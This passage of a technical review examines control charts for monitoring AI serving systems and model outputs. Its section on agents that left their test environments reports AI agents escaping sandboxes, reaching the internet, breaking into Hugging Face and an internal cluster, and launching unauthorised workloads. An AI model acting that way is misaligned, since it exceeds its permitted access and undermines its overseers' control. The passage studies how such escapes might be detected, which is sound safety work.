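Some serving failures cannot be detected from certain resource metrics, even with the right comparison. In fault-injection tests, Scheinert and colleagues saw model replicas become unavailable until the software restarted them, while GPU utilisation and memory use stayed the same because the serving software had reserved those resources in advance. Comparing these two metrics across peers would have missed the outage, but a count of completed requests should reveal it.

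GPUs that jointly run one copy of a model are better peers to compare, because they work on the same requests in step. *Kunlun Anomaly Troubleshooter* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses this at Alibaba Cloud. Its detector groups identical functions running on different GPUs and flags any whose duration is too many standard deviations from the group's mean. It achieved a precision of 0.884 and a recall of 0.936. The alarm rule is close to that of a Shewhart chart, but the input is a detailed trace with thousands of events per second, which contains far more information than resource metrics.

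Small groups limit this rule too. If one GPU in eight is consistently slow, its typical z-score can't exceed √7, or about 2.6, however slow it gets. The operator therefore needs either a threshold below that or a score that replaces the mean and standard deviation with a median and a measure of spread that one bad GPU can't distort.

When a data centre caps the power of all its GPUs, they slow down together, so comparing them with one another shows no difference. Liu and colleagues therefore also compare repeated runs of the same function on a single GPU. This could detect a cap that begins partway through a task, but if the cap was there from the start, both comparisons would look normal. To detect such a cap, an operator would need an outside reference, such as a benchmark result from before the cap.

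### FBDetect

Meta's FBDetect looks for software changes that make a service slower or more expensive to run. Even a tiny increase in processor use wastes many machines across a fleet of millions of servers. FBDetect compares a service with its own past, using CUSUM as part of its first step. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how FBDetect scans about 800,000 series of measurements from hundreds of services.

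FBDetect analyses a stored stretch of one metric rather than updating a CUSUM chart with each new reading. It combines CUSUM with expectation maximisation to find the point that best divides the data into two parts with different means, then tests at the 1% level whether two means fit better than one. Even if the false-positive rate were really 1%, one scan of 800,000 unchanged series would produce about 8,000 false candidates. The true number is probably higher, because server metrics are autocorrelated and the algorithm chooses the most favourable dividing point before the test.

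The next filter removes temporary changes, and Meta's engineers redesigned it twice. The first version looked for a second shift in the opposite direction, but it discarded real regressions when the metric dipped briefly afterwards. The second tested for a downward trend and checked whether the metric had returned to its historical level. It failed when the historical data contained a spike, because a lasting increase then looked normal by comparison. The current version also sorts values into 20 ranges and checks whether the pattern after the change was common before it.

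To account for seasonality, FBDetect separates the series into a repeating cycle, a trend and a remainder. It removes the cycle and checks whether the median still differs before and after the change. Later steps discard small changes, merge duplicates and remove cases where programmers merely moved code between functions.

The table follows one month of sudden changes on FrontFaaS, a Meta platform that runs on more than half a million machines:

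| Stage | Candidates left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection with CUSUM | 3,960,000 | n/a |
| Temporary changes | 10,850 | 99.7% |
| Seasonality | 8,460 | 22% |
| Changes below the size threshold | 5,150 | 39% |
| Repeats from overlapping time windows | 4,600 | 11% |
| Similar changes in the same type of metric | 1,120 | 76% |
| Code moved between functions | 650 | 42% |
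| Duplicates across metrics and time windows | 210 | 68% |

The table shows that CUSUM on production metrics needs considerable further processing before engineers can use its output, but not that CUSUM is almost always mistaken. Wang and colleagues count a temporary change as a false positive even if a server failure caused it, because they are looking for lasting effects of software changes. An operator looking for failing GPUs might want many of the alarms that this filter removes.

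FBDetect found regressions as small as 0.005% of a service's processor use, and the median confirmed regression was 0.048%. The smallest detectable change is proportional to √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance of the readings and n is their number. Much of FBDetect's sensitivity comes from reducing the variance by measuring individual functions within a program. If one function normally takes 0.1% of the processor time, an increase of 0.005% of the total is a 5% increase for that function. In a simulation, detecting a change of this size required data from 50 million servers when measuring whole programs, but only 50,000 when measuring separate functions.

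FBDetect also takes hours to find such small changes. For these, it compares four hours of data with the previous ten days, then uses another six hours to check whether the change lasts. A separate setting for FrontFaaS runs every half hour and looks for changes of at least 3%, but even this is slow when a service has stopped answering users.

FBDetect's accuracy is hard to establish. Developers explicitly judged 70 of 217 reports from one month, calling 49 real and 21 false. They marked most of the others as resolved without saying whether they were real. Wang and colleagues also compared FBDetect with three detectors from Yahoo, including one based on a fixed number of standard deviations. Only one of Yahoo's detectors could keep its false-positive rate below 2%, and it then missed 84% of the real regressions. But the test included only real regressions that FBDetect had already reported,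 and the researchers assumed that it had missed none.

FBDetect was less useful for AI training at first. Wang and colleagues examined 16 regressions in how PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, prepares models to run on GPUs. Users reported most of them before the monitoring tools did. Meta then added metrics such as the longest preparation time on any GPU. It also began repeatedly running fixed benchmarks, which avoid much of the variation in real workloads, and giving the results to FBDetect. This helped find a software change that increased one model's latency by 5% and its GPU memory use by 9.9%. FBDetect still examines each metric separately, so its results support using CUSUM as a component of a detector but provide no evidence about multivariate CUSUM.

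### When the readings disappear

Some GPU failures stop the readings that all these detectors need. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) distinguishes thermal drift from detachment at a computing centre in Göttingen. In thermal drift, a GPU slowly becomes hotter than its workload explains. In detachment, which engineers call "falling off the bus", the operating system suddenly loses contact with the GPU. The GPU's temperature, power and utilisation may look normal until the readings stop.

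CUSUM and moving-average charts suit thermal drift because the shift is small and persistent. The researchers tested something similar, a robust z-score averaged over five time windows, along with two machine-learning detectors. They set each detector to flag 1% of windows, which produces one or two alerts per machine per day when a new window starts every ten minutes.

The detectors first used GPU data alone. Adding data about the machine and the monitoring system, such as how many readings had arrived, left the z-score's average warning time at about 17 minutes but raised its median from zero to 10 minutes. For an isolation forest, the average rose from 20 to 70 minutes and the median from zero to 15. The warnings were of unusually persistent temperature drift rather than confirmed GPU failures, so they don't show that an operator could have saved a job 70 minutes before a crash.

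Bidollahkhani and colleagues examined five detachment incidents with complete records. In each, some or all of the GPU's readings disappeared at or just after the estimated time of failure. The times agree partly because the researchers estimated the time of failure from the drop in the number of readings. The data were also ten minutes apart, so they could have missed a warning sign lasting a minute or two. Missing readings can still be useful. In June 2025, a GPU's readings disappeared many hours before the centre's health check detected the fault.

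If the software behind a T² chart fills a gap with the last known value, a dead GPU will look healthy indefinitely. Averaging over the remaining GPUs can also hide the loss. When one of four GPUs running at 90% stops reporting, the average of the other three is still 90%. Minder fills gaps with the nearest reading, so it could also miss a dead GPU, but ByteDance also uses regular heartbeat messages to check that machines are alive.

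A simple separate rule, such as an alarm after four consecutive missing readings, is a better way to detect a GPU that stops reporting than adding the number of reporting GPUs to the T² chart. That number never changes on a healthy server, so the covariance matrix would have no inverse. If readings are due every ten seconds and 1% go missing at random on healthy servers, the rule would detect a loss in about 40 seconds. With one such alarm on each of a thousand servers, it would give roughly one false alarm every 12 days. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent because missing readings tend to come in groups, for example when the monitoring software restarts.

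The alarm should also take account of which readings are missing. If one GPU stops reporting while the rest of the server continues, the likely cause is the GPU or its driver. If a whole server stops reporting, the server or its network connection may have failed. If hundreds of servers stop at once, the monitoring system is a likely cause. The operator also needs an up-to-date list of which GPUs should be running, because autoscaling removes healthy servers every day.

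A GPU that returns after a restart may still be unreliable. One server in Göttingen had three GPU detachments in ten months, and another had two in about a month. A T² chart would show each recovered GPU as normal again, so Bidollahkhani and colleagues recommend keeping a failure history for each machine and moving machines that fail repeatedly to less important work.

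## Incident reports and the failures resource metrics miss

Minder and FBDetect look for machines and programs that have slowed down or broken. Incident reports also cover failures in which every machine worked normally, and they often record who or what first detected the problem. None of the reports below describes a T² or CUSUM chart, so they are better evidence of which failures a chart would have to detect than of how well it would detect them.

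### Four years of incidents at Microsoft

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from Microsoft's generative-AI services, which include Azure OpenAI. The incidents date from June 2020 to February 2024. The researchers compared them with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services:

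| | Generative-AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents reported by monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |

Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The figures are no longer current, and the gap may have narrowed as the services matured.

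The researchers also classified the main symptom of a smaller set of high-severity incidents. Performance had degraded in 49.8% of them. In another 35.7%, something had failed to deploy, such as a customer's fine-tuned model or the computing resources it needed. The remaining 14.5% were cases of invalid inference, in which the service returns a result without reporting an error, but the answer is bad or a content filter has malfunctioned.

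Invalid inference probably explains only a minority of the human reports, even though ordinary monitors can't judge an answer. If people reported every such incident, and the same mix of symptoms applied at all severities, invalid inference would account for 14.5 of the 38.3 percentage points. Most of the rest would be slow or unavailable services, which a monitor could in principle have detected.

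These figures don't measure how a T² chart would perform. The one monitor that Chen, Yan and colleagues describe in detail uses a fixed threshold on a single metric, opening an incident when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. Their false-alarm rate is the share of alarms that turned out to be false, whereas a control chart's is the share of healthy readings that trigger an alarm. A T² chart with a false-alarm rate of 0.27% and a reading every ten seconds raises about 23 false alarms a day on one server. If it also detects one real fault a week, more than 99% of its alarms are false, compared with 11.0% at Microsoft.

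The 61.7% is a share of recorded incidents, which exclude failures that nobody noticed, so it is not the share of all failures that monitors caught.

### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published accounts of two periods when answers got worse while the service kept running. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes the first, in August and September 2025.

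The first bug, a routing error, began on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a new context window, or maximum input length, of a million tokens. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message. Routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Engineers fixed the routing logic on 4 September.

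The second bug came from a change on 25 August that misconfigured servers using Google's TPU chips. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. Engineers rolled the change back on 2 September.

The third bug was in the compiler that prepares programs for TPUs. To choose the next token, the software first picks out the most probable candidates, and the bug sometimes made it drop the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. They rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. The postmortem gives no affected share for either TPU bug.

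Users exposed the problems. In its status notice, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanks them for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs. McAllister gives several reasons why Anthropic's own checks had missed them:

- The evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.
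- The three bugs overlapped and had different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.
- Nobody had a clear way to connect online complaints with recent infrastructure changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately link them to the load-balancing change.

The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

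Failures that produce errors can be much quicker to resolve than the routing bug, which lasted 30 days before engineers fixed it. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026) records an incident that the company opened at 14:33 on 10 January and closed at 15:41. Investigation and repair took 68 minutes, but the notice doesn't give the errors' start time, so the detection delay is unknown.

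### Three product changes in 2026

The second period involved changes to Claude Code and related products, while the inference servers worked as intended. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces the complaints to three changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had not shown how much users would mind the difference. The change was a deliberate trade-off announced in the product, so there was no bug for a check to find.

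On 26 March, engineers introduced a change to make it cheaper to resume an idle session. The software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it repeat the deletion on every later turn, so Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made earlier choices and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. After user reports, engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

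The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the instructions one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. They reversed the change on 20 April.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in user feedback. Shewhart originally faced the same problem with measurements of manufactured parts. Users are also slow to detect failures when they doubt their own judgement. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that many users assumed the problem was theirs, and that seven weeks passed between the first change and the explanation.

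### Traces a chart might have found

The last column of this table is inference. Nobody has tested a control chart on the telemetry from these faults.

| Fault | Dates | Affected share | Possible change in resource metrics (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% at the peak | More traffic and shorter prompts on long-context servers |
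| Wrong characters | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Not given | Probably none |
| Dropped tokens | 25 August to 12 September 2025 at the latest | Not given | Probably none |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Not given | Fewer output tokens, faster answers |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Not given | More cache misses, slower first token |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Not given | Fewer output tokens |

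A chart is least likely to detect the two TPU bugs, because the faulty answers may have been about as long as correct ones. Broken code in those answers might have led some users to try again, but the extra requests would be hard to distinguish from ordinary demand.

Whether a control chart caught the routing error would have depended heavily on what it tracked. Suppose that misrouted requests took 20% longer and that the average latency of all Sonnet 4 requests normally had a standard deviation of 5%. (Both figures are invented.) The average would have risen by 0.16% (0.03 standard deviations) at first, which is too little for any practical chart to detect, and by 3.2% (0.64 standard deviations) at the peak. A separate chart for the long-context servers would have avoided this dilution, because the number of misrouted requests there grew roughly twentyfold. But the increase followed a deliberate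 load-balancing change, so an engineer might have dismissed the alarm as expected.

The deletion bug is the best candidate, because it made Claude Code's requests miss the cache. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly. In effect, some users were reporting a change in resource use before the company connected it to the loss of quality.

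The agent platform that Zheng and colleagues studied gives a rough idea of how much a cache bug could increase prefill work. Suppose every prompt had the median length of 70,000 tokens, 6.3% of requests found nothing in the cache, and the rest found 98.1% of their prompt. The average request would need prefill for about 5,660 tokens. If a bug made another 1% of requests miss the cache completely, the average would rise by about 690 tokens, or 12%. In practice the early part of a prompt might still be in the cache, which would make the rise smaller.

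Such a rise would also have been informative because Anthropic had designed the change to reduce the number of uncached tokens. A CUSUM could have estimated when the increase began, and engineers could have compared that date with the release on 26 March.

The other two changes in 2026 would have looked like improvements. Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort to make answers faster and added the length limit to make them shorter. T² responds to shifts in either direction, so it might well have raised an alarm on 4 March, but an engineer checking the metrics would have seen the intended result. A chart that responds only to increases in latency would not have raised an alarm.

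### How common silent failures are

Just over half of the public incidents Bajaj collected were silent, meaning people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, usually weeks or months later. This collection gives a broader figure than the six faults at one company, which can't show how often quality fails silently elsewhere.

The sample probably exaggerates the share. It comes from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and published postmortems, and failures that a monitor catches within minutes rarely lead to court cases. One of the six failure classes is also silent by definition. Microsoft's 14.5% isn't a better estimate, because it comes only from high-severity incidents that someone noticed and investigated in detail.

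According to Bajaj, a known measurement would have revealed most of the silent failures in several of the classes if anyone had deployed it. For example, a check against the airline's written policy would have caught the Air Canada chatbot's mistake.

Quality can also fail silently during training. A one-line error in TRL, a widely used training library, made it miscalculate some model updates. The training loss still fell as expected, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification. GPU metrics would probably have looked normal too.

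### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. Developers often turn off safeguards in these tests to measure what a model can do, so the incidents are unrepresentative of ordinary use.

The largest case involved OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents that were supposed to be isolated used an internal software-package service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They later broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The table lists the signals that exposed this and other events.

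| Event | What exposed it | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview leaves a test environment, reported in April | Unexpected email to a researcher | Person |
| OpenAI agents exchange messages and reach the internet, May | Staff observation | Person |
| OpenAI agents probe the research network, June | Alert for a port sweep, in which a program checks many possible entry points | Network rule |
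| OpenAI agents overload the package service, 4 July | Monitoring alert after the service went down | Availability |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | AI-assisted analysis of security telemetry at Hugging Face | Security monitoring |
| OpenAI agents take control of an internal cluster, July | Unusual calls to the system that manages identities | Security rule |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems, from April | Review of old test transcripts in July | Retrospective review |

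In the first case, reported in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), the testers had told the model to attempt an escape. The model not only reached the researcher but also published details of its actions online.

Of these signals, the alert after the July outage is the closest to a resource metric. Heavy agent activity had made the package service unavailable, so a chart of the service's load might have raised an alarm earlier, though this too is untested. An earlier alarm might not have changed much. According to OpenAI's technical report, the port-sweep alert on 27 June led responders to the evaluation and its improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run. After the outage, engineers removed the shared credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents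 were back on the internet the next day.

In the same incident, agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster on 19 July, and responders later shut down six unauthorised workloads that the models had created. New workloads use processors and memory, which a resource chart can track, but six may be too few to stand out. In a hypothetical cluster with 10,000 similar workloads and a standard deviation of 2% in total processor use, six more would raise the total by 0.06%, or 0.03 standard deviations. Comparing the running workloads with a list of approved ones would be a much better test.

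Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection largely to its own AI systems. SecurityBrief UK describes a language model that sorts security telemetry and picks out significant signals. These systems analyze what happened in each event, which processor and memory readings don't record.

OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate probably benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had used its investigation to improve the monitoring.

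OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. A misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told it was not. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed them either.

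The network traffic in these runs probably varied widely. One model scanned about 9,000 targets, which might have stood out on a chart of outgoing connections. In another incident, models gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Even copying all of it would have produced very little traffic. In the third, a model published a malicious software package, which the public registry's own security systems removed after about an hour.

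Such runs are so rare that even a chart that detected all six would have raised mostly false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, it would have flagged about 381 harmless runs. In an environment that is supposed to be sealed, a rule that flags any outside connection is simpler and should rarely raise a false alarm.

That rule doesn't help when the agent is allowed to use the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, in which testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. To detect those actions, a monitor would have had to distinguish permitted connections from forbidden ones. There may be other cases that are not yet known. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), citing Reuters, reported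 in August that OpenAI was investigating further escapes.

### Why incident reports cannot give a false-alarm rate

Incident reports help find failures that existing monitors missed, but they mostly leave out the periods when nothing went wrong. Calculating a false-alarm rate requires the number of healthy readings and the number of alarms among them. Without that rate, a bad detector can look excellent. For example, a detector that raised an alarm every morning regardless of the data would have raised one within a day after each of Anthropic's six quality faults began.

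The reports can't give a complete detection rate either, because they omit failures nobody has discovered. Anthropic's transcript review comes closest, since it covered a defined set of runs, but its count is complete only if the reviewers recognised every incident.

A company with stored telemetry could measure both rates by replaying it through a chart. For the deletion bug, Anthropic could set control limits for cache misses and prefill tokens using data from before March 2026, run the chart through the end of April, and count the alarms in weeks with no known fault. It would have to decide beforehand whether an alarm after a planned product release counts as false, since that choice would affect the result. Opus 4.7, for example, was released on 16 April, the same day as the length limit, and a more verbose model would have increased output tokens while the limit reduced them.

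## The same charts applied to model outputs

When a model gives wrong answers at normal speed, a chart can detect the failure only if somebody grades the answers. The statistical method hardly changes, because a CUSUM can accumulate grades as easily as memory readings. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes monitoring deployed language models this way, using scores linked to quality or safety. It reports no experiment, but several other researchers have tested charts of this kind.

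The score measures failure more directly than any resource metric, but it is much harder to obtain. A GPU can report its power draw every few seconds with almost no overhead. A person may need several minutes to decide whether an answer is right, and in medicine the correct diagnosis may not be known until weeks after the scan. Many operators therefore use a second model to grade answers, though it can also make mistakes.

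### When accuracy falls from 90% to 80%

Suppose a model normally gets 90% of its answers right, and the operator wants to know quickly if this falls to 80%. The likelihood form of the CUSUM, applied to right and wrong answers, is called a Bernoulli CUSUM. Each graded answer changes the running sum by

correct: log(0.80/0.90) = −0.118

wrong: log(0.20/0.10) = +0.693

About six correct answers cancel one wrong answer. With a limit of log(100), or 4.6, seven wrong answers in a row trigger an alarm. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, the alarm comes after about 90 graded answers on average. If accuracy is still 90%, a false alarm comes about once in 3,800 answers.

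Detecting such a large drop takes ninety answers because each right or wrong answer contains little information. At 90% accuracy, the standard deviation of a single result is 0.3, so a 10-point fall is a shift of only a third of a standard deviation. If the service receives one request a second and the operator grades 1% of them, detection takes two and a half hours, and false alarms are about four days apart.

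Small drops take far longer to detect. Anthropic's routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Even if the bug had made all of those answers wrong, accuracy would have fallen only from 90% to 89.3%. A CUSUM designed to detect that drop, with the same limit, would need about 13,000 graded answers, or two weeks at the same grading rate.

### A Bernoulli CUSUM for model providers

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so many companies sell access to the same one. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that answers can differ greatly between providers. On a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B scored 96% at one provider and 56% at another that charged six times as much. On a test of general knowledge, the more expensive provider scored only 3 points lower.

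The FACET routing system sends each request to the cheapest provider that has passed a test for that task. A Bernoulli CUSUM chart monitors each approved provider, with the same limit of 4.6 as in the example. The chart is set to detect a fall of at least 10 points from the accuracy measured at approval.

The researchers tested the system by replaying recorded answers and degrading a good provider partway through. A simpler system that retested every provider after every 400 requests sent 17.3% of requests to a provider below the required accuracy. Adding FACET's monitor to that system cut the share to 0.45%. The monitor also compares each provider with its best rival, so the improvement can't be attributed to the CUSUM alone.

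FACET did worse when accuracy declined gradually. Its detector let through 5.3% of requests, compared with 1.3% for the best alternative. One likely reason is that the CUSUM was designed to detect a drop of a specific size. In the 90-to-80 example, the sum tends to fall back towards zero while accuracy is above about 85.5%, so the chart largely misses the early part of a slow decline.

He and colleagues also ran FACET on live providers for 36 hours and 538 requests. No provider's quality collapsed in that time, so the run did not test whether the CUSUM could detect a real failure. It did show that the approval rule was rejecting good providers based on very few answers, so they raised the minimum from 12 answers to 20.

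### Monitoring confidence

Some models give a probability with each prediction. A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, events it gives a 90% probability should happen 90% of the time. Franck and colleagues developed a CUSUM that raises an alarm when a model stops being calibrated.

The chart compares the model's probability p with an adjusted probability,

g(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

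where δ shifts the odds up or down and γ makes the predictions more or less extreme. The operator chooses δ and γ to represent the loss of calibration that the chart should detect. If γ is 0.5 and δ is 1, a prediction of 90% becomes 75%. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability that an image contains a vehicle. If it does, the running sum changes by log(0.75/0.90), or −0.18. If it contains an animal, the change is log(0.25/0.10), or +0.92. Confident mistakes therefore count heavily, while a mistake at 50% changes nothing.

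With a fixed limit, the false-alarm rate would vary because the predictions keep changing. So at each step, the researchers simulate thousands of charts for a perfectly calibrated model that makes the same predictions. They set the limit so that a chosen fraction of the charts still running would raise an alarm at that step. With a fraction of 1 in 200, false alarms in the simulations came every 205 to 234 readings on average. When the predictions lost calibration, the chart took 28 to 43 readings to raise an alarm with one prediction per reading, and 16 to 20 with three.

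The researchers then trained a neural network to tell vehicles from animals without showing it any birds or aeroplanes. The chart gave no alarm during the first 3,500 test images, which also contained no birds or aeroplanes. After that, half of the images showed one or the other, and the chart raised an alarm at image 3,533, after about 16 bird or aeroplane images.

This is a single run, so it doesn't give an average delay. The lack of alarms in the first stretch is also weak evidence about the false-alarm rate. The researchers had set that rate at 1 in 100,000 per image, and even a rate five times as high would probably have produced no alarms there. They tried four versions of the chart, each designed for a different kind of miscalibration, and only two detected the new images. An operator who doesn't know how calibration will fail would have to run several versions and allow for the extra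 false alarms.

The method is a CUSUM, but it tracks only one variable and needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. It can find problems that a chart of accuracy or ranking would miss. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of models that predicted kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but their probabilities became less reliable.

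### Harder questions or a worse model

A model's accuracy can fall because the mix of questions has changed, even if the model is as good as before. Suppose a model gets 98% of easy questions right and 82% of hard ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 90%. If hard questions rise to 80% of the total, its accuracy drops to about 85%.

Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, simulated this with mammograms. They changed the share of one group of patients halfway through and charted sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the model finds. They report that CUSUM quickly detected the resulting drops in groups for which the model performed poorly. Such an alarm is useful to a hospital because more patients are getting unreliable results, but an engineer who looked for a broken model would find nothing. Sensitivity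 also takes a lot of data to measure. Only 3.4% of images in the larger dataset were positive, so a batch of 100 contains about three positive cases.

The operator can adjust for the question mix by monitoring each task separately, as FACET does. When He and colleagues pooled the evidence from three tasks, 6.7% of requests went to a provider that was disastrously bad at the task, compared with none when providers were approved separately for each task. The operator can also compare each result with what was expected for that case. The calibration CUSUM does this automatically, because a model that reports low confidence on a hard question receives only a small penalty for a wrong answer.

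### Charts without labels in two hospitals

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) applied Hotelling's T-squared and CUSUM to medical AI. They used two commercial products to read stored chest X-rays from two NHS trusts, and did not check whether the products' findings were correct.

The T² part monitored the images. A neural network turned each of 898 X-rays into a long list of numbers, which principal component analysis reduced to 27 variables. T² exceeded its limit of 53.3 for 78 images, or 8.7%. If the variables had been normally distributed, only about 0.2% would have exceeded it, so the chi-squared formula would have been badly wrong here. The researchers set the limit by resampling the same images, with a rule that flags a little under 10% of them almost by design, so the number of alarms is uninformative. It is more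 encouraging that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, such as poor positioning, but the researchers don't report how common such problems were among the other images.

The CUSUM charts tracked how often each product reported each finding, such as a mass in the chest, compared with the rate expected for the patient's age and sex. They were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. They raised four alarms, three for one product and one for the other, even though neither vendor had updated its software during the study. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole study, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. Forty findings monitored in both directions would produce four false alarms on average, so chance could explain all four. Changes in the patients other than age and sex could also explain them.

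Both analyses cover only one of the two trusts, because the software deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days and the researchers tried to extract the other trust's data too late. The study shows that hospitals can run these charts, but it contains no known failure, so it can't show whether the charts would detect one.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

When an engineer has just changed a model, a one-time comparison may be more useful than a chart. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for whether a faster or smaller version has lost accuracy. Both versions answer the same questions, and the test uses only the questions that exactly one version answers correctly.

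Suppose the old version gets 90 of 100 questions right and the new one gets 80. On 14 questions only one version is right, the old one on 12 and the new one on 2. If the versions were equally good, each of those 14 questions would be equally likely to favor either version, and the chance of the old version getting 12 or more of them would be 0.6%. Treating the two scores as results from separate sets of questions would give a probability of about 2%, which is weaker evidence.

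Pairing helps because it removes the variation caused by which questions were asked. If the versions disagree on a share f of N questions and are equally accurate, the variance of the difference in their scores is f/N. For unpaired scores with accuracy a, it is 2a(1 − a)/N. With a typical accuracy of 50% and disagreement on 10% of questions, pairing cuts the variance from 0.5/N to 0.1/N, the same reduction as using five times as many questions.

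Kübler and colleagues ran the test on 25,282 questions. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B:

| Change to the model or hardware | Fall in accuracy (points) | Questions with a different result | Probability if equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, same test repeated | −0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Different GPUs | −0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| 8-bit key-value cache and attention | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
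| 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | Below 10⁻¹⁴ |

The third and fourth rows show why the share of changed answers is a poor measure of quality. The two versions differed from the original on almost the same share of questions, but only the second was worse. Guan and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-4 changed a quarter of its answers to a radiology exam over several months. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model got worse.

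The test also exposed what looks like a serving bug. A 4-bit version of a larger Llama model scored 18% instead of 57% on vLLM, but lost much less in a spot check with different serving software.

The abstract highlights detecting drops as small as 0.3 points, but that result is marginal. The researchers combined the benchmarks in three ways and counted a model as worse if any of the three p-values was below 5%, which allows false positives in up to 15% of comparisons. For the 0.3-point drop, the p-values were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. Correcting for the three tests would lower the threshold to 1.7%, which none of these p-values meets.

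Questions that both versions always get right, or always get wrong, use compute without adding evidence. The researchers ran the original model ten times with a little randomness and dropped the questions whose result never changed. This removed almost half of a 12,032-question benchmark and kept 86 to 89% of the useful disagreements. The test isn't designed to be run every night, though needing less compute makes that more tempting.

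### Testing every day

If an engineer runs a test with a 5% false-positive rate every night on fresh questions, it gives a false alarm about once every 20 nights. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that a common rolling z-test, repeated after every new grade, raised a false alarm on 75% of recordings in which nothing had changed.

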